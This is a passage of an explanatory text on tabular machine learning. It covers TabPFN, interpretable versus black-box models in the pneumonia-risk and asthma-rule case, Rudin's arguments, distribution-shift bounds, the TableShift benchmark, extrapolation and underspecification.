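The 2025 TabPFN was trained on about 130 million synthetic tables. Each had a random number of labelled rows, up to 2,048, for a total of more than 100 billion. If a hospital gives TabPFN the records of 200 patients, the training set is still small on a learning curve, because the horizontal axis counts only labelled rows from the new table. A decision tree trained on the same records has only those 200 rows and its procedure for choosing splits.

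This doesn't make the held-out test any less valid, as long as the test rows played no part in fixing the network's weights.

Pre-training affects a network's answers for inputs unlike any labelled row. The tree built from Russell's 12 restaurant visits has a leaf for hungry visits to a full French restaurant, and anyone can check that no example supports it. A pre-trained network would give a probability for the same visit, based partly on which kinds of rule were common in its synthetic tables. A different mixture of tables could change that probability even if the 12 visits stayed the same, as with the copied column and the coin tosses.

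Outside knowledge can also go into a model that people can read. Yakushev and his co-authors had GPT-5, a large language model, build single decision trees. It received the training examples and a short description of each column, and could grow, test and edit the tree in up to 20 rounds. In one experiment, they removed the glucose column from a diabetes dataset and gave GPT-5 only a description of it. The resulting tree still used glucose and did about as well as a tree built with the glucose data.

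Leakage is a concern again because a language model may have seen a public dataset before. To test for this, the researchers kept the descriptions but scrambled the training data, so that GPT-5 could score well only from memory. On a fitness-class dataset, the AUC fell from 0.818 to 0.515, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### What a person can read

*Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists TabArena's methods, and none of them is a single decision tree. Yakushev and colleagues report results for single trees on the 17 smallest datasets. The table gives the AUC for some of their methods, averaged over the eight two-class datasets, and for two of those datasets separately.

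| Method | Average of eight | Fitness class | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree, default settings | 0.660 | 0.615 | 0.672 |
| Single tree, tuned | 0.778 | 0.800 | 0.799 |
| Single tree built by GPT-5 | 0.793 | 0.818 | 0.820 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 0.839 | 0.814 | 0.907 |
| TabPFN (2025 version) | 0.844 | 0.824 | 0.919 |

A tuned single tree's AUC is about 0.06 lower than XGBoost's, a gap more than ten times the one between XGBoost and TabPFN. The single tree's disadvantage is small on the fitness data and large on the marketing data, and it varies even more when the task is to predict a number. On a dataset of aircraft wing noise, the single tree's typical error is 2.99, compared with 1.41 for XGBoost and 1.05 for TabPFN. On insurance costs, the single tree has the lowest error of the three, though the difference is within the margin of error.

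AUC is a hard test for a single tree because every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same score. A tree with ten leaves can sort patients into only ten levels of risk. A tree with default settings does worst because it keeps splitting until each leaf contains one class, and then it gives nearly every input a score of 0 or 1. If a user only needs a yes or no, the tree's disadvantage may be smaller. But the tuning selected the depth that predicted best, regardless of the number of leaves, so a tree kept small enough to read could do worse.

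An XGBoost model is hard to read, even though it consists of trees. Suppose it has 300 trees, each with up to six tests in a row and 64 leaves. To predict one case by hand, a person would make up to 1,800 comparisons and add up 300 numbers, which is possible in an afternoon. To know how the model treats every case, the person would have to work out which of its 19,200 leaves can occur together. A leaf that adds 0.5 to the total doesn't determine the prediction by itself, because other trees may subtract more. Even ten trees with eight leaves each can combine in up to 8¹⁰ ways, or about a billion. A random forest has the same problem, because all its trees vote on the answer.

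Checking even one TabPFN-3.5 prediction by hand isn't practical. Using each of the network's 220 million weights just once, at one multiplication per second, would take about seven years, and the network uses most of them many times. The function it applies to a particular table depends on both the weights and all the labelled rows, so it changes when someone adds a patient. Prior Labs also keeps secret the method behind TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, the highest-rated version.

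Hollmann and colleagues suggest interpreting TabPFN with SHAP, which divides each prediction among the columns according to their contributions. They found CatBoost harder to interpret than TabPFN because CatBoost's predictions jump as the inputs change. SHAP can reveal that a model relies on a column it should ignore, but a list of important columns doesn't show what rule the model applies to them. In the problem with 11 yes-or-no inputs, the majority function and the parity function both treat all the inputs alike. If every combination is equally common, SHAP rates all 11 inputs as equally important on average for each function, although the two functions give different outputs for 772 of the 2,048 combinations.

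## Pneumonia risk, an accurate network that was not used

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University compared a neural network with more readable models for identifying pneumonia patients whose risk of dying was so low that they could stay at home with antibiotics. Home treatment is far cheaper than a hospital bed and often safer. Doctors were meant to act on these predictions, whereas TabArena's scores have no consequences for the people described in its tables.

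### Sorting 14,199 patients

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of the patients died. Clinical experts chose 46 attributes, including age, asthma, blood pressure and chest X-ray findings. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The neural network had eight hidden units and about 600 weights. The other models included logistic regression, a program that learned if-then rules, and a tree that could place a patient partly in one branch and partly in another.

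Ordinary accuracy was a poor guide. Predicting survival for everyone would have been correct for 89.6% of the test patients, but every patient who died would have been sent home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, found the same problem with the rule learner. When both kinds of mistake counted equally, the rules were correct for 89.9% of patients but labelled 422 of the 451 who died "low risk". They then made each such death count as much as 30 survivors wrongly labelled "high risk". The new rules were correct for only 44.6% of patients but were far more useful, because they put 1,521 patients (34.9%) in the low-risk group, of whom 15 (1.0%) died.

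The researchers compared all eight models by taking the patients each model rated safest, from about 10% of the test set up to 60%, and counting the deaths among them. At every group size, the eight death rates were within one percentage point of each other. In a separate check with 11 random splits of the data, an average of 0.9% of patients died in the network's safest 30% and 2.9% in its safest 60%. A one-point difference is large when rates are this low, but chance could explain most of the differences between the models. The researchers estimated that distinguishing logistic regression from the other models would take a further study of at least 27,000 patients, and more than a million for some pairs.

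The network's lead looks bigger in a second dataset. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, trained models on up to 1,601 patients to predict death, severe complications or an emergency admission to intensive care. They tested them on 686 others. These are the AUCs for three of the models:

| Training patients | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,601 |
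|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.836 | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.863 |
| Rules | 0.814 | 0.839 | 0.823 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.829 | 0.828 | 0.774 |

The wide gap between the network and logistic regression appears only at the last point, where logistic regression suddenly got worse. The researchers suspected that the way they had selected its attributes was the cause. The network was an average of ten networks with 15,104 weights each. A set of 35 rules came within 0.012 of it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

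### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a later paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), explains why the network was never used with patients. Rich Caruana had been on the original team. On one of the two datasets, the rule learner had produced a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

The rule was true of the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. Without hospital care, they would have been at much greater risk than other patients. Following a model that rated them "low risk" would therefore mean withholding the care that had protected them.

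The project had planned a clinical trial, and the network's accuracy made it a strong candidate. The team judged the network too risky and used logistic regression instead. Caruana and colleagues don't say who decided. Logistic regression had learned the same thing about asthma, but the researchers could fix this by changing one weight from negative to positive.

They could also have repaired the network, for example by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they worried that it might have similar faults nobody had found. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive extra care and survive more often, and the network might then recommend sending them home. A more accurate network might even have learned more such patterns than the rules had.

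This account appeared almost two decades after the first study, and the 1997 paper mentions neither the asthma rule nor a decision against the network. It does describe trained networks as hard to inspect and hard to add medical knowledge to. In 2005, many of the same researchers, including Caruana, still presented a network as their best model. They estimated that following its advice could save American emergency departments about $1.5 billion a year, but stressed that the estimate was preliminary.

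### How a harmful rule improves the score

A small example shows why a held-out test would favour the asthma rule. This table describes 100 severely ill patients, all of whom went to hospital. The numbers are invented, with death rates much higher than in the real data so that a plain prediction of "dies" or "survives" makes sense.

| Invented figures | Patients | Died in hospital | Would have died at home |
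|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20 | 1 | 8 |
| No asthma | 80 | 56 | 70 |

A model without asthma as an input must make the same prediction for all 100 patients. The most accurate one is "dies", which is right 57 times, and doctors who follow it admit everyone. A model with the asthma rule predicts "survives" for the 20 asthma patients and "dies" for the rest. It is right 19 + 56 = 75 times, so the rule raises held-out accuracy from 57% to 75%.

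If doctors sent home anyone the second model expected to survive, eight asthma patients would die among the next 100 patients of the same kind, instead of one. The model's accuracy would fall to 68%, because only 12 of the 20 asthma patients would survive, but it would still be above the first model's 57%. Someone who monitored only accuracy would therefore keep the second model, despite the seven extra deaths it had caused. Retraining on the new records wouldn't remove the rule, because most asthma patients would still survive.

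More data from the same hospitals would only make the rule look more certain. If 5% of asthma patients die under intensive care, a sample of 200 estimates that rate with a margin of about 3 percentage points, and a sample of 20,000 narrows the margin to 0.3. Neither sample contains information about the 40% who would die at home. In the 1997 study, the network's learning curve showed little improvement beyond about 3,000 patients, and the researchers reasonably concluded that more records of the same kind were unlikely to help. A curve that was still rising wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. Hoeffding's guarantee didn't cover the planned use because the claim was about patients at home and the test patients were all in hospital.

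The researchers acknowledged this gap in their 1997 paper, where they stated their assumption that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They explained that the ideal data would come from randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, which would be unethical. The readable rule identified a specific group of patients for whom the assumption was false.

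The second dataset included patients treated at home, but it still did not show how the hospital patients would have done there. The 2005 network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of them (1.3%) had one of the serious outcomes. Doctors had sent only 280 home, also with five serious outcomes (1.8%). But 132 of the network's 394 had been treated in hospital. The paper's other figures imply that three of the five serious outcomes were in this group, a rate of 2.3% even with hospital care, compared with 0.8% among the other 262, whom doctors had also treated at home. The savings depend on sending patients like those 132 home, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their outcomes at home are unknown.

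### A model made of curves

Caruana and his co-authors returned to the 14,199 patients in 2015 with a generalised additive model. It calculates the probability of death, p, from a sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Each x is one attribute, and each f is a curve that converts that attribute's value into risk points. Logistic regression is the special case in which every f is a straight line. The program finds the curves with boosted trees, but each tree tests only one attribute, so all the trees for age add up to a single curve that a person can see in one graph. An ordinary XGBoost model mixes many attributes in each tree and can't be separated this way. The researchers also added ten terms for pairs of attributes, such as age with cancer, which they displayed as coloured maps, bringing the total to 56 terms.

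Suppose the constant β₀ is −2.2, a risk of 10%. The graphs show that being 86 adds about 0.35 points to a patient's score and that a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1 more. If nothing else changes the score, the total is −0.85 and the risk is 30%.

The table gives AUCs for this dataset and for a larger one used to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
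|---|---|---|
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

The researchers report that the old network's AUC on the pneumonia data was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's, so it was probably around 0.86, about the same as the additive model's. With 451 deaths in the test set, each pneumonia AUC has a margin of error of about 0.02 either way. The order of the models is therefore uncertain, but there is no sign that making the additive model readable lowered its score.

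The model's curves again showed asthma lowering the risk. A doctor can set that term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other terms. The repaired model would probably score slightly worse on the old test set, because asthma patients in that set did survive more often. None of these patients stayed at home, so the records can't show how far to raise the risk, and someone has to supply that number from medical knowledge.

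The graphs also revealed oddities in the data. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database stored both normal and missing readings as zero, and about 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In a talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95, and said it would still be unsafe to use until an expert could understand and edit it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, extends this to courts, lending and other areas where a mistake can do serious harm. She disputes the common belief that readable models are necessarily less accurate, arguing that the differences between methods are often insignificant when the columns of a table have a natural meaning. In her work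 on failures in New York's electrical grid, methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding a model's results let her team correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing methods did.

She also objects to adding a second model to explain an unreadable one. Like a tree that mimics a network, the explanation is wrong wherever its predictions differ from the original's, and the user can't tell where they differ. Even an explanation whose predictions always match the original's may use different attributes. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in American arrest data, so a simple model based on race could imitate one that never used race.

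Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. A program called CORELS found a list of three rules that was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
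- anyone with more than three previous offences

CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises the error rate on the training set plus a penalty λ for each rule. With λ = 0.01 and 1,000 training examples, an extra rule has to correct at least ten mistakes. Rudin argues that older tree programs such as C4.5, which choose one test at a time, may use 200 conditions where five would do. In her view, this gives readable models an undeserved reputation for being either inaccurate or too long.

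COMPAS is weaker evidence about neural networks than it first appears. By her account, experts designed it without machine learning, and it is unreadable mainly because its owner keeps it secret. The three rules were as accurate as COMPAS, but a more accurate model might have been possible. However, she cites other studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted rearrest about as well as readable ones.

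Rudin suggests banning unreadable models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs equally well. A weaker proposal would only require organisations to publish the accuracy of a readable alternative. She had not found a high-stakes problem that needed an unreadable model but accepted that one might exist. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes a little further and says it is unclear whether an unreadable model is ever necessary.

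### Do people find the faults?

The pneumonia project offers mixed evidence on this. The original team noticed the asthma rule but missed two similar patterns, despite having readable models and doctors to read them. In the 2015 curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier or more intensive treatment.

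The asthma rule was easy to notice because it contradicted what doctors know. A false pattern that agrees with expectations is much harder to catch. Even Russell and Norvig found the restaurant tree's accidental preference for Thai food at weekends interesting. People can also invent an explanation for almost any curve. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and the second how doctors treat the very old, or either might be an accident of the data. Caruana and his co-authors left open which explanation is right. A reader who "corrected" every surprising curve could easily remove a real effect.

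Some faults don't appear in the curves. The 1997 database recorded each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some of those readings must have come after the decision to admit, which the model was supposed to guide. A graph of risk against blood pressure doesn't show when the readings were taken, so one has to read the description of the data to find this fault.

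A model's size also affects how easily people can understand it. The readmission model had 4,456 terms, and its makers did not try to examine them all, showing only the six largest contributions for each of three patients. At one minute per term, reading the whole model would take about 74 hours. The rule sets in the 1997 study contained 204 rules on average, and when rules disagreed about a patient, the program took a weighted vote. Each rule was readable, but reading one was not enough to tell what the model would predict.

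Experiments in which people run a small model by hand measure only whether they can follow the arithmetic. The arithmetic in the asthma rule was correct, and finding the fault took knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma patients.

### What readability adds when the data mislead

Every readable model in this case learned that asthma was protective, because all of them were trained on records shaped by the same hospital care. Choosing a readable model gave people a chance to notice the error but did not prevent it.

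The team inferred that the network had learned the rule too, but they could have checked by changing "asthma" from no to yes for every test patient, running the network again and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. The same test works for all 46 attributes, so simple faults of this kind can be found without interpreting the network's weights. The test is less reliable when an attribute's effect depends on several others. For example, asthma might lower the predicted risk in young patients and raise it in old ones, leaving an average change near zero. The additive model limits this problem because its attributes can combine only in ten pairs, all of which are displayed.

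Additive models are also harder to interpret when attributes tend to occur together. If the researchers had deleted the asthma column and retrained, the curves for wheezing or chronic lung disease might have absorbed part of its effect. Caruana and his co-authors warn that the curves describe correlations, and that adding or removing a column can change the other curves. So editing the asthma curve in the finished model is safer than deleting the column and retraining.

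The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies by dataset. The loss was negligible for the pneumonia deaths. On the marketing data that Yakushev and colleagues used, a tuned single tree fell well short of TabPFN, even though the columns had ordinary meanings. Rudin could fairly reply that an additive model or a better tree might have closed much of that gap, as the 2015 model did for pneumonia. But we can't assume that without trying such models, which her weaker proposal would require organisations to do.

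Small losses in accuracy can also matter. Cooper and colleagues calculated in 2005 that each percentage-point cut in admissions from emergency departments would save about $89 million a year, and they used this to argue for the most accurate model available. Their calculation assumes that the patients sent home would do as well as they had in hospital, which the asthma rule gives reason to doubt.

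A trial can test that assumption without anyone reading the model. In 1997, the team proposed giving the predictions to some doctors, chosen at random, and comparing their patients with those of the other doctors. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial of this kind with 1,743 pneumonia patients and a different risk model. Doctors who saw its predictions used fewer hospital resources, and their patients did no worse. An average over all patients can hide harm to a small group. A trial of the network would therefore have needed to count outcomes for patients with asthma separately, and someone would have had to think of doing so.

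## Testing on data from other places and times

The patients used to test the pneumonia models came from the same 78 hospitals and two years as the patients used to train them. Another hospital, or the same hospital ten years later, treats a different mix of people. A distribution shift is a difference between the source of the training examples and the source of the inputs a model receives in use. To measure its effect, researchers compare accuracy on held-out examples from the training source (in-source accuracy) with accuracy on labelled examples from another source (out-of-source accuracy).

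### How far the error can move

Call the original source P and the new one Q. Suppose that the model stays the same and that one rule gives the right answers in both places. The model is then wrong on a fixed set of inputs, E. Its error rate on P is P(E), the share of P's inputs that fall in E, and its error rate on Q is Q(E). The total variation distance between the sources is the largest difference in share that any set of inputs A can have:

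TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

Since E is one of those sets, it follows that

|error on Q − error on P| ≤ TV(P, Q)

Like Hoeffding's inequality, this bound holds for any model, readable or not. Suppose that in one town restaurants are empty on 20% of visits, have some patrons on 50% and are full on 30%, and that a model trained there is wrong on 5% of visits. In a second town, the shares are 20%, 45% and 35%, but visits of each kind are otherwise the same. No set of visits differs in share by more than 5 percentage points between the towns, so the model's error in the second town is at most 10%.

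Someone who knows exactly what changed can set a tighter limit on the error. No kind of visit is more than 35/30 times as common in the second town as in the first, so if the error is 5% in the first town, it can't exceed 5% × 35/30, or about 5.8%, in the second.

The bound gives no information when the sources don't overlap. If a hospital trains a model on patients under 65 and uses it on patients 65 and older, the older group makes up 0% of P and 100% of Q. The distance between P and Q is then 1, and the error on Q could be anything from 0% to 100%. This problem always occurs when a table has a date column and someone uses the model on later records, because no training record has those dates.

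The distance between two sources is hard to measure even when they overlap. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that finite samples can't be used to estimate it accurately for arbitrary sources. With ten numerical columns, almost every record is unique, so two samples may have no record in common even if they come from the same place.

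They replaced it with a distance that considers only the sets of inputs on which two models of a chosen kind can disagree. Roughly speaking, one trains a classifier to tell records from P and Q apart, and the sources count as close if it does little better than guessing. This needs no labels from the new source, but the theorem adds a margin for sampling error:

4√((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m)

Here m is the number of records from each source, δ is the accepted risk, as before, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that models of this kind can label in every possible way. For a perceptron with nine inputs, d is 10. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 records from each source, the margin is 158 percentage points, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about two million records from each source.

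### When the right answers change

The bound also depends on the right answers staying the same. Suppose a model predicts perfectly whether a household qualifies for a benefit with an income limit of £20,000. The government raises the limit to £22,000, and 8% of households have incomes in between. The households are the same as before, so the total variation distance is zero, but the model is now wrong about 8% of them.

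Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a short derivation of the bound with an extra term for this:

error on Q ≤ error on P + TV(P, Q) + D

D is the share of P's inputs on which the old and new rules differ. Ben-David and his co-authors expect D to be small in practice. It may not have been small in the pneumonia data, since patients with the same record could survive in hospital but die at home. Unlabelled records from the new source can't show how large D is, because the inputs may look the same even when the rule has changed.

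Testing the model on new labelled data from Q avoids these assumptions. With about 740 examples, Hoeffding's inequality again guarantees that the measured error is within 5 points of the true error on Q, no matter how Q differs from P. But 740 patients from one hospital are weaker evidence of how a model will do at hospitals where it hasn't been tested than 740 patients spread over twenty hospitals.

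### Beyond the edge of the training data

How a model behaves far from its training examples depends on its form. Suppose y = 2x, the training examples have x = 0, 1, 2, ..., 10, and the model has to predict y at x = 20.

A decision tree that predicts numbers gives the average of the training answers in each leaf. Suppose the right answer is always 2x and the training inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10. If the tree splits until each leaf holds one example, the last leaf covers every x above 9.5 and contains the answer 20. The tree therefore predicts 20 at x = 20, where the right answer is 40, and still predicts 20 at x = 1,000. Boosted trees have the same limit, because each tree in the sum gives a constant prediction beyond its last threshold.

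Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted total if it is positive and zero otherwise. With one input, a ReLU's output is flat on one side of a bend and a sloping line on the other. A network with one hidden layer of these units adds up their outputs, so its predictions form a series of connected straight lines. If the last training point is x = 10, y = 20, and the last bend lies below x = 10, a network that passes through that point with a slope of 2 predicts 40 at x = 20. With a slope of 1.9, it predicts 39.

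The network's fitted curve can also bend beyond the training data. A unit that turns on only above x = 15 outputs zero for every training example, so backpropagation never changes its weights. Its random initial weights still affect the prediction at x = 20.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that a ReLU network's predictions approach a straight line along any direction outward from the origin, where all inputs are zero. The proof covers extremely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained in tiny steps. In experiments with ordinary networks, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range (R² > 0.99).

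It may still be the wrong line. They also proved that, with enough examples, such a network learns a linear rule everywhere if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. With a single input, the only directions are positive and negative. Training data from 0 to 10 cover only the positive direction, so the guarantee doesn't apply here, though it would for data from −10 to 10. In their experiments, errors outside the training range were much larger when the data left out some directions. Ages and incomes are never negative, but standardising a column moves its zero to the middle of the data, which can help meet the condition.

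A network's predictions far from the training data also depend on the type of unit. The outputs of the units Rumelhart and colleagues described in 1986 level off at 0 or 1, so the predictions of a network built from them level off too, as a tree's do.

For some problems the tree's behaviour is correct. A car park that charges £2 an hour up to a daily maximum of £20 fits y = 2x for stays of up to 10 hours. For a 20-hour stay, the tree correctly predicts £20, while the network predicts £40. If the rule is y = x², both are wrong. At x = 20 the correct value is 400, but the tree predicts 100 and a network that continues with the slope at x = 10 predicts 300. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks failed outside the training range on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

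In a yes-or-no problem, the network converts its total into a probability, which approaches 0 or 1 as the total continues in a straight line away from zero. The network can therefore be most confident about inputs that resemble none of its training examples. With any model, a program can flag inputs outside the range of a training column, but this check misses unusual combinations of ordinary values.

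### Fifteen tasks with a change of source

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) chose 15 yes-or-no tasks on real tables. For each task, they picked a column that could differ between training and use, such as region, school or type of insurance. They trained models on rows with some values of that column and tested them on rows with other values. In the voting task, the training examples are survey respondents from outside the American South, and the out-of-source test uses Southerners.

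The comparison covered 19 methods, including boosted trees, several kinds of network and methods designed for distribution shift. Each method had 100 tuning trials, scored only on examples from the same sources as the training data. The training sets ranged from 2,220 people to four million, and only two had fewer than 5,000.

The table gives in-source and out-of-source accuracy, in per cent, for nine of the tasks. The third column is the score for always giving the original source's more common answer. The plain network has ordinary hidden layers.

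| Task | What differs | Always the same answer | CatBoost | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Education | 96.6 → 94.8 | 97.3 → 96.2 | 97.3 → 96.0 |
| Income | Region | 67.9 → 60.2 | 83.2 → 81.4 | 82.8 → 81.3 |
| Voting | Region | 80.4 → 75.4 | 88.3 → 85.5 | 89.2 → 86.0 |
| Hospital readmission | Source of admission | 58.4 → 50.6 | 65.9 → 61.8 | 64.8 → 61.2 |
| Lead in children's blood | Poverty | 97.1 → 92.0 | 97.1 → 92.0 | 97.1 → 92.0 |
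| Low college completion | Type of institution | 87.3 → 68.9 | 95.7 → 88.5 | 94.7 → 84.5 |
| Public health insurance | Disability | 77.6 → 36.4 | 81.4 → 69.0 | 80.8 → 61.2 |
| Home equity loans | Estimated credit risk | 74.5 → 43.1 | 72.7 → 58.2 | 73.4 → 53.8 |
| Pupil's next answer | School | 69.5 → 43.7 | 94.3 → 58.4 | 93.3 → 58.3 |

The better of tuned XGBoost and LightGBM on each task dropped by between 1.25 points (income) and 34.5 points (the pupil's next answer). These drops aren't typical, because Gardner and his co-authors kept a task only if boosted trees had a statistically significant drop, and where several splits were plausible, they chose the one on which the trees dropped most. The benchmark therefore shows how large a drop can be, but not how often drops that large occur. The selection may also slightly disadvantage the trees in a comparison with networks.

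Some of the drops in score have little to do with what the models learned. On the lead task, every method scored the same as a program that always answers "no", and that score fell by 5 points because high lead levels were more common in the new source (8.0% of children instead of 2.9%). The same is true of nearly every method on a sepsis task, and most methods on the loan task also matched the constant answer. A tie between a tree and a network on such a task is not evidence that either learned anything useful.

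### Trees and networks in the new source

Gardner and colleagues divided each method's out-of-source accuracy on a task by the best that any method reached on that task, then averaged the results across tasks. CatBoost averaged 99.4%, XGBoost and LightGBM each averaged 96.4%, and the plain network averaged 96.1%. FT-Transformer, the best of the more elaborate networks, averaged 96.8%, though it was not practical to train on two intensive-care tasks. More than half of CatBoost's lead over XGBoost comes from the loan task, where XGBoost scored 43.1%.

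XGBoost did better than the plain network out of source on seven tasks, did worse on five and tied on three. In-source accuracy was a poor predictor of which model would do better out of source. On five of the 11 tasks where their in-source scores differed, the leader changed in the new source. Some of these reversals could be due to chance, but not the one on public health insurance, where each test set had at least 500,000 people. On that task, the network scored 0.3 points higher than XGBoost in-source and 4.9 points lower out of source.

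Across all tasks and methods, however, in-source and out-of-source accuracy correlated at 0.81. Part of this correlation comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. Every good method scores above 95% on unemployment in both sources and below 70% on hospital readmission. This difference raises the correlation but doesn't help anyone choose between two models for the same task.

In-source and out-of-source scores are also somewhat correlated within tasks. On public health insurance, for example, CatBoost had the highest score on both. But the nine boosted-tree and ordinary network methods scored between 80.3% and 81.4% in-source and between 58.8% and 69.0% out-of-source. A learning curve based on in-source scores would have made these nine methods look almost equal.

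Accuracy dropped more on tasks where the share of "yes" answers changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. In-source accuracy and this change together accounted for 99% of the variation in out-of-source accuracy. Predicting accuracy on a new source this way requires knowing its share of "yes" answers, which is sometimes available in public statistics even when individual labels don't exist.

If only the share of each class has changed, and the members of each class look the same as before, Bayes' theorem gives the correction. In the loan task, the share of "yes" answers rose from 25.5% to 56.9%, so the odds rose from 0.34 to 1.32, a factor of 3.86. Multiplying the odds for a predicted probability of 30% by this factor raises them from 0.43 to 1.65, a probability of 62%, which changes the answer from "no" to "yes". The benchmark gave its methods no information about the new share, and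 the methods designed for such changes did not remove the drop.

Methods designed to perform equally well in every source often had smaller drops in accuracy, but mainly because their in-source accuracy was lower. The size of the drop is therefore a poor target by itself, since random guessing would produce no drop.

### Pre-trained networks on shifted tables

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* tests nine pre-trained networks, including four versions of TabPFN, on the voting, lead and loan tasks. It reports drops in AUC of 0.003 to 0.060, with the largest on the lead task. These drops look far smaller than those in accuracy partly because a change in the share of each class doesn't by itself affect AUC. On the loan task, the networks' in-source AUCs were between 0.70 and 0.74, so even after the drop they could still rank new applicants with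 some success, although XGBoost's yes-or-no answers in TableShift were worse than guessing.

The study included no trees, so it doesn't show that pre-trained networks cope with distribution shift better than boosted trees. It used 37,548 voting records for training, nine times as many as TableShift, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. According to the text, every network lost accuracy on every dataset, but the chart includes a few that improved slightly. The comparison of pre-training on real and synthetic tables counts TabPFN as trained on real tables, although Hollmann and colleagues trained the 2025 version on synthetic ones.

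*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests TabPFN-2.5 and the second version of TabICL on 14 datasets. Seven are ordinary tables, such as heart disease and income records. For the other seven, separate networks first turned images or text into columns of numbers. The losses in accuracy ranged from catastrophic to negligible. The study also measures what share of harmful shifts different warning signals detect when the user accepts false alarms in 5% of harmless cases.

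### Same score, different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied models that had nearly the same held-out score but behaved differently in other settings. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many such models.

The simplest example is an epidemic model with two readable parameters, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. At the start of an epidemic, almost everyone can still catch the disease, and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Early case counts can therefore be used to estimate only this difference, not β and D separately. A model with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and one with β = 1.2 and D = 1 both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the first predicts that 30% of the population will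 be infected at the peak, and the second predicts only 1.5%.

Both models fit the early data, so choosing between them takes outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious. Different small trees can also fit the same data. In the restaurant problem, five attributes tied for the second test, and breaking the tie differently would have produced another tree that also fits all 12 visits.

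The researchers trained 50 copies of one neural network image classifier, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. On ordinary test photos, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photos did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

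Copies can differ even more than their average accuracy shows. On photos of objects in unusual settings, their scores had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, but two copies gave different answers on 51% of the photos. On ordinary photos, they disagreed on 16%.

Medical models varied too. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training set than on the standard test, though the new test had only 287 images. In another experiment, researchers trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, using five seeds for each of three types of unit. The networks had similar held-out scores, but the scores fell and spread out when the researchers changed the recorded time of day in the test data and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. For two networks that differed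 only in their seed, the decisions that changed were mostly at different points in patients' records.

Learning the asthma rule made models more accurate on those hospital records, so retraining with another seed would not have removed it. With underspecification, by contrast, both good and bad models fit the training data, and which one the program returns depends on chance. Correcting underspecification may therefore not reduce accuracy on data from the original source. In a preliminary test, a kidney model trained without any time information scored as well as the original.

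Linear models have this problem too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 of them to predict eye pressure from genes. Some gene variants nearly always occur together, so each model used one variant from each such group, and the choice differed between models. All the models had similar scores on British participants, but their scores on other participants varied far more. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135.

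TableShift gives some contrary evidence. It repeated the experiment with new seeds for five methods on three tasks, and accuracy hardly changed in either source. It didn't report whether the repeated models made the same predictions for the same people.

### How both findings can be true

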